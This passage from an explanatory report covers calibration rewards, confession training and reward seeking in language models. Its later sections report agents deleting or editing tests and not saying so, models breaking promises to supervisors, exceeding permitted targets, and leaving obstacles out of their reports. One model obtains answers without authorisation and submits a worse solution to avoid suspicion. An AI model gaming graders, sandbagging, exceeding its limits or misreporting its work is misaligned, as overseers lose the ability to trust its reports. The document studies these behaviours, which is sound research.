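| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, calibration error on mathematics problems was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same.

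The improvement transferred only partly to new tasks. This matters for honesty because nobody grades most of a model's answers once it is in use. Right-or-wrong training had made calibration on new tasks slightly worse than in the untrained model. RLCR cut the calibration error on these tasks from 0.46 to 0.21, but a confidence that is off by 21 points on average is a poor guide for a risky decision.

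The calibration error of 0.03 also makes the confidences look more informative than they are. Always answering "62.1%", the model's overall accuracy, would have given a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was only a little better, at 0.21. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

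Calibration can also look good by coincidence. After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on almost every question. It answered about 90% of one easy set correctly, so it appeared well calibrated there.

Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model trained with a right-or-wrong reward had an error of 0.34 even when it wrote an analysis. The size of the benefit depended on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, the error was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after right-or-wrong training. With Qwen3-8B the gap was smaller, with an error of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after right-or-wrong training.

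### Which rewards secure both accuracy and calibration

RLCR pays the same correctness reward whatever the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let that reward vary with confidence and worked out which rewards never make it profitable to give a worse answer or misstate confidence. There are two conditions:

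- As the stated confidence c rises, the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one must grow in the ratio (1 − c) to c, or else stay constant.
- At confidences near 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR meets both conditions. As the confidence c rises, its reward for a right answer grows at a rate of 2(1 − c) and its penalty for a wrong answer grows at a rate of 2c. Both are 0 at a confidence of 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails the second condition because, at a confidence of 0, a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

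Tan and colleagues also proved that all such rewards are mixtures of Kalai and colleagues' tests with different thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. RLCR is a simple case. An equivalent form of those tests gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is the threshold. Suppose the model states its confidence q, and t is then drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is above t, the answer counts; otherwise, the model is scored as abstaining. The average score is qa + (1 − q²)/2, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half the RLCR reward plus a constant, so RLCR in effect trains the model for every threshold at once.

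Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to see whether models exploit unsafe rewards in practice. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath, and on HotpotQA with paragraphs missing.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% |
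| RLCR | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% |

The two unsafe rewards made the model's accuracy collapse on DeepMath but lowered it only slightly on BigMath. On HotpotQA, the model gave up mostly on hard questions, as the theory predicts, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

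This conflicts with an earlier result from Damani and colleagues, who also trained a model on HotpotQA with the log score. It reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of giving deliberate wrong answers. They suggest that the behaviour depends on the data and the size of the model. Their test also supplied every paragraph needed to answer, so it might have missed a model that deliberately answered only hard questions wrong. The smaller model in the later experiment, however, deliberately answered many easy ones wrong too. The incentive to give deliberate wrong answers is certain, but nobody can yet predict when a model will learn to do so.

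A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. The theorem describes the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not reach it. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which could be useful where confident errors are especially harmful. A model trained on it got 33% of the easy DeepMath questions right, compared with 53% for one trained on the right-or-wrong reward.

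### Confidence in several answers

A model that gives one answer at a time can state confidences that are inconsistent across answers. Damani and colleagues asked their RLCR model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidences in the different answers. The total was about 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, although only one of the answers could be right.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. This suits problems such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor wants to know all the plausible causes of a patient's symptoms.

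The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR. Accuracy and calibration error are for each model's top answer.

| Task | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, three answers | Calibration error, one answer | Calibration error, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

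On medical diagnosis, the three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, against 0.65 for three separate attempts by the ordinary RLCR model, but the top answer was right less often. On HotpotQA, calibration became much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. Well-calibrated confidences would have left most of the probability for answers the model hadn't listed. The reward favours doing this, but the model didn't learn to do it during training.

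### Calibrated judges and direct scoring

RLCR needs an answer key to determine which answers are right. When there isn't one, developers often use another language model as a judge, but judges tend to be overconfident. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is right, and adjusted those probabilities to fit 1,024 labelled examples. They then used the adjusted probabilities as the reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. The judge came from their own company, FuturixAI.

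After 100 training steps, the model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reward came from the answer key. Random rewards added less than one point, so most of the gain came from the judge's information. On the model's own answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built from the same model.

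The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Training with the judge still helped, though training with the answer key worked slightly better. This is a concern because people most need a judge for problems they cannot easily check themselves.

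Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if the right answer is known and the possible answers form a short list. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes a model that gives a probability for every option in a decision, such as which office should handle a court document. One way to train such a model is to let it pick an option at random according to its probabilities, then reward it with 1 − p if the option was right and −p if it was wrong, where p is the probability it gave that option. Antunes and colleagues show that, on average, this changes the model in the same direction as reducing its Brier score directly, but half as strongly. Training directly on the Brier score therefore aims at the same result without the noise of random picks.

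The random method is still useful when the developer sees only the result of the chosen action. For example, sending a document to the wrong office doesn't reveal which office was right. Direct scoring is also harder when a model writes its answers freely, because nobody can list all the possible answers.

A developer can still use direct scoring to train a second model that judges whether a given answer is right. The separate confidence model in the HotpotQA experiment worked this way, and its calibration was close to RLCR's. On the mathematics problems, the two had the same calibration error, 0.10. RLCR transferred slightly better to new tasks, and it is more convenient because it runs one model instead of two.

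### What a correct probability leaves out

Calibration is part of honesty, because a model that states 90% confidence but is right half the time misleads its user even if it never deliberately states a false fact. But RLCR scores only the answer and the confidence. A model might give an answer 70% confidence because the name in it seems familiar, but write that two paragraphs confirm it. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model gets the full reward for its confidence, and the false explanation does not reduce that reward.

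Damani and colleagues found some evidence of this gap. On mathematics problems, RLCR improved the model's calibration, but the model's analyses of its uncertainty remained generic and often weren't connected to particular steps of the solution. To test whether such analyses contain useful information, the researchers trained other models to read the RLCR model's HotpotQA output and predict whether its answers were right. The analyses helped small predictors but made little difference to one with seven billion parameters. They therefore contain some information about uncertainty, but this doesn't show that they describe the real reasons for the model's stated confidence.

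One variant of the model learned from examples of good analyses before RLCR training on mathematics. On questions from other subjects, it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR, but its calibration error was 0.18, the lowest of all the models trained on mathematics. Instructing it not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

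The model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer will be marked correct, which may differ from whether the answer is true. In the HotpotQA training, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key, so a model could learn to state low confidence in a true answer with unusual wording.

This difference matters more when a model can fool the grader. In the earlier coding example, honest work passes the tests 70% of the time, so under a right-or-wrong reward, deleting the tests scores 0.3 more on average. With RLCR, deleting the tests and stating 100% confidence scores 1, while honest work with a stated confidence of 70% averages 0.49, so the advantage grows to 0.51. The cheating model's confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because the tests do pass every time, but the user couldn't tell from it that the model had deleted them.

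## Honest self-reports and reward hacking in trained and deployed models

Like calibration, accuracy-based credit does not distinguish cheating from honest work. A component that predicts that a trick will be rewarded is accurate whenever the trick works, so it keeps its credit. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will then use the trick.

Suppose an agent writes short programs and a grader runs tests on them. In 80% of tasks the tests are sound, and correct code earns a reward of 1. In the other 20%, one test is wrong. For example, it might require a word counter to find three words in "hello world". Correct code then earns 0, while code with a special case for the faulty test earns 0.7, because the grader deducts 0.3 for untidiness. The agent can see which tests are faulty.

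With payoff-based credit, the agent might rely on the general rule "write correct code", which earns an average reward of 0.8. Accuracy-based credit replaces that rule with two narrower ones, because the general rule's prediction of 0.8 is wrong on every task. One narrower rule predicts a reward of 1 when the tests are sound, and the other predicts 0 when a test is faulty.

| | Payoff-based credit | Accuracy-based credit |
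|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward for correct code, faulty test | 0.8 | 0 |
| Predicted reward for the special case, faulty test | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| What the agent writes when a test is faulty | Correct code | The special case |
| Average measured reward | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Tasks with correct code | 100% | 80% |

The same improvement that helped the delivery agent on wet days makes the agent cheat here. The payoff-based agent stays honest only because it has a poor model of the grader. If the special case earned 0.9, that agent would cheat too.

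Accuracy-based credit can still help when a high reward comes from luck. If the grader crashes and passes broken code, a component that predicted a reward of 0 for that code loses accuracy-based credit, whereas it would gain payoff-based credit. But this protection weakens as an exploit becomes more reliable, and developers have the most reason to worry about reliable exploits.

A more useful benefit is that the agent keeps a record of the fault. It keeps the rule "when a test is faulty, correct code earns 0" because the rule is accurate, just as XCS keeps rules that accurately predict failure. A developer who can read the rules and has an independent way to recognise correct code could list the grader's faults by looking for cases where wrong code has a higher predicted reward than correct code. A language model has no such rules to read, so the developer has to look for signs of the fault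 inside the network or ask the model about it.

### What models know and what they tell users

There is some evidence that models contain information about their graders and about how easily an environment can be hacked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings from several AI developers. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

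Agents also write about such conflicts in their reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on tasks where a test contradicted the specification. In 454 of them (97%), two language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, both found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning.

The agents' reports to their users varied widely by model. One agent edited the test file, reasoning that a human auditor would understand because the test was objectively wrong, and then submitted no report. Failing to notice that a test contradicts the specification therefore explains very little of the silence. But an agent can notice the contradiction without intending to deceive. This one seems to have regarded its edit as a repair, and a user who heard about it might have agreed.

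### Rewarding a confession separately

In OpenAI's work on confessions, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty separately from the task, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026).

Keeping the reward for honest reports separate from the task reward matters because combining them can teach an agent to hide its cheating. In the earlier coding example, deleting the tests earns 1 and honest work averages 0.7. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from the task reward whenever the agent admits to cheating, an agent that cheats gets 0.5 if it confesses and 1 if it stays silent. If the confession instead has its own reward, 1 for a true account and 0 for a false one, the agent keeps its full task reward and gets another 1 for confessing.

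Cheating and confessing earns 2 in total, while honest work with a truthful "nothing to report" earns 1.7. Cheating still earns 0.3 more, as it did without the confession reward. The confession reward gives the agent no reason to cheat less, so any reduction in cheating has to come from how the developer uses the confessions. The developer can safely use them to repair the faulty test, but lowering the agent's reward for what it admits would give it a reason to hide its cheating again.

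According to *Split Personality Training*, the confessions had a low rate of false negatives, which are cases of misconduct that the model fails to admit. This rate depends heavily on whether it is a share of all answers or only of those with misconduct. If a model misbehaves in 10% of its answers and admits half of these cases, its unadmitted misconduct is 5% of all answers but 50% of the answers with misconduct. The 5% figure is how often a user gets an answer with unadmitted misconduct, but the 50% figure is a better measure of whether the model confesses when it has misbehaved.

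Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting an honest persona in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model answers, so training it cannot harm the model's abilities, but it also cannot make the main answer more honest.

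A model's self-report is more useful if it includes things an outside reader could not work out. *Split Personality Training* cites research in which language models had this kind of privileged access to information about themselves. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, after which the models were more likely to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests. This is encouraging because developers can hardly check for hidden goals, while simple mistakes are easy to check.

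### Models that side with their grader

Honesty learned from a reward may last only as long as the model expects to be rewarded for it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on its conclusion.

Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of reward. A reward seeker might avoid faking a test result because a grader would probably notice, but it behaves well only as long as it expects a competent grader.

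Reward seeking is hard to measure because an honest model and a reward seeker act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader wants one thing and another authority wants the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership double ones.
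2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and measured how far the behaviour followed the grader.

Describing both authorities was necessary. In early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others probably agreed with it, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

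The main subjects were four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. This rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The models' choices in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to all authorities.

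Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
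|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, which the researchers attributed to the amount of text about honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

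In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail without the edit, made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known authority. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training. Their explanation is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but a method biased towards finding grader-pleasing would have given the same result. This problem affects the comparison between checkpoints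 less, because a constant bias would not produce a rise from one checkpoint to the next.

Models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards give more direct evidence that learning to cheat makes a model more responsive to the grader's preferences. For one feature of coding style that had nothing to do with cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

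Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applies the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and does not replicate the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this result to show why Olmo was unaffected.

### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

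Training can make a habit more common even if the habit doesn't increase reward. Suppose a model boasts in half of its reports, and the answers with boastful reports happen to be better, with an average reward of 0.6 against 0.4 for the rest. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, boasting rises from 50% to 60% of reports, even though the grader never looked at the reports. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives this change as the covariance between trait and reward divided by the average reward, here 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

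*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small artificial policy where reward depended on the quality of an action and a trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely tracked both changes. Accuracy-based credit would have the same weakness, since a habit can accompany accurate predictions as easily as high rewards.

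Reward seeking could spread for a stronger reason, which is that it is useful in many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* sets this out in a toy model that divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't:

expected reward = P × S + (1 − P) × L

P is the share of attempts that reason about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest, which depend on task-specific skills. Suppose P is 1%, S is 0.6 and L is 0.3. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, with all three quantities on a log-odds scale, the gradient for P is P(1 − P)(S − L), or about 0.003. The gradient for L is (1 − P) × L(1 − L), or about 0.21, which is 70 times as large. On a single task, the model will probably become good at the task before reasoning about reward becomes common.

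Now suppose there are 100 tasks, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while task skills don't transfer at all. The pushes on P add up to about 0.30, while each task's own skill still gets a push of 0.21. If the total amount of training stays the same, each skill gets a hundredth of the practice, but reasoning about reward is practiced on every task. *Physics of RL* also finds that the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over.

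The model's simplicity is a limitation. It treats every attempt as one of two kinds, allows no learning to carry over between them, and adds up transfer between tasks linearly. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward seeking. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, and only experiments can show how much of the benefit goes to thinking about the grader.

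Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account of the pressures that make traits more common and tests it on language models. It likewise predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Rewarding components for predicting reward accurately would not obviously help with reward hacking. A good model of the grader helps predict reward in every task, so accuracy-based credit would favour it too. Such a model is harmless while it is only used to answer questions, but becomes harmful when the agent uses it to choose actions, as XCS does with its reward predictions whenever it isn't exploring.

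The content of the training matters as well as its variety. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training and under adversarial pressure. Højmark and colleagues would answer that a reward seeker also does well on alignment tests if it recognises which behaviour scores well. The benchmarks alone can't show whether the model has acquired the traits or is seeking reward, but changing its beliefs about the grader, as in the promise experiment, could help.

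### Observations of released models

Current models cheat often enough that developers encounter it in ordinary work. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, models routinely try to score well by writing fixed answers for test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR found that the model had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

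Later models have improved in some of these respects. After AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

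Honest reporting did not improve along with behaviour. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently report the obstacles but often didn't unless prompted. Such an omission can be as harmful to a user as a false statement, because a report written without the missing file looks the same as one based on it.

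This evidence doesn't show which kind of credit caused the behaviour. Successive models differ in data, size, safety training and instructions, and OpenAI changed many of these at once. The omissions might come from a grader that scored tidy reports higher, from a habit that merely accompanied successful work, or from something else. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model that differ only in how their reports are rewarded. The experiments on o3 and on the reward-hacking models come closer to this, but they used unreleased models and a narrow range of coding tasks.

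### Who scores the report

Rewarding honest reports requires a judge to decide which reports are honest, and at the scale of modern training the judge will usually be another language model. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, because a model that has cheated earns more reward on average by confessing whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. The figures below are invented, but they show how whether confessing earns more can depend on the kind of misconduct.

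| Misconduct | Chance that the judge accepts an admission | Chance that the judge accepts a denial | Report that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a test file | 95% | 10% | Admission |
| Inventing the reason for a choice | 60% | 85% | Denial |

The deleted file is visible in the record, so the judge can check it. Nothing in the record shows that the reason was invented, so the judge may mark a truthful admission of it as a mistake. Training on this judge's verdicts would teach the model to confess what the developer could have found anyway and to deny the rest.

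Making the judge accept more admissions doesn't solve the problem. If it accepted all of them, the model could get the highest score by confessing to everything, and the user couldn't tell which confessions were true. The judge also has to penalise false confessions, which again requires accurate information about what the model did.

Models can learn to exploit weak judges. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in self-evaluation and another that allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A model can also deceive a judge without seeking a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would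 look suspicious if anyone checks".

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* used two judges, which removes some errors that only one judge makes but not the errors they share. One of the judges was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest level of detected cheating that METR has recorded. That doesn't show that Sol misjudged the reports, but it suggests that few judges are free from doubts about their own honesty.

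A developer can rely less on judges by deliberately creating a problem for the agent, such as breaking a test or removing a file that the task requires. A program can then compare the agent's report with the record of what the agent faced and did. The Scientist AI proposal would go further and put the question to a separate predictor whose training doesn't depend on the consequences of its answers.

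Planted cases still cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought of. They also don't solve the problem seen in the late o3 checkpoint, which kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and 13% of the time when it had learned the opposite. A model that confesses because it expects the grader to reward honesty would pass every planted case it recognised as a test. The useful measurement is how often a model admits to misconduct when it has been led to believe that nobody will score the report.
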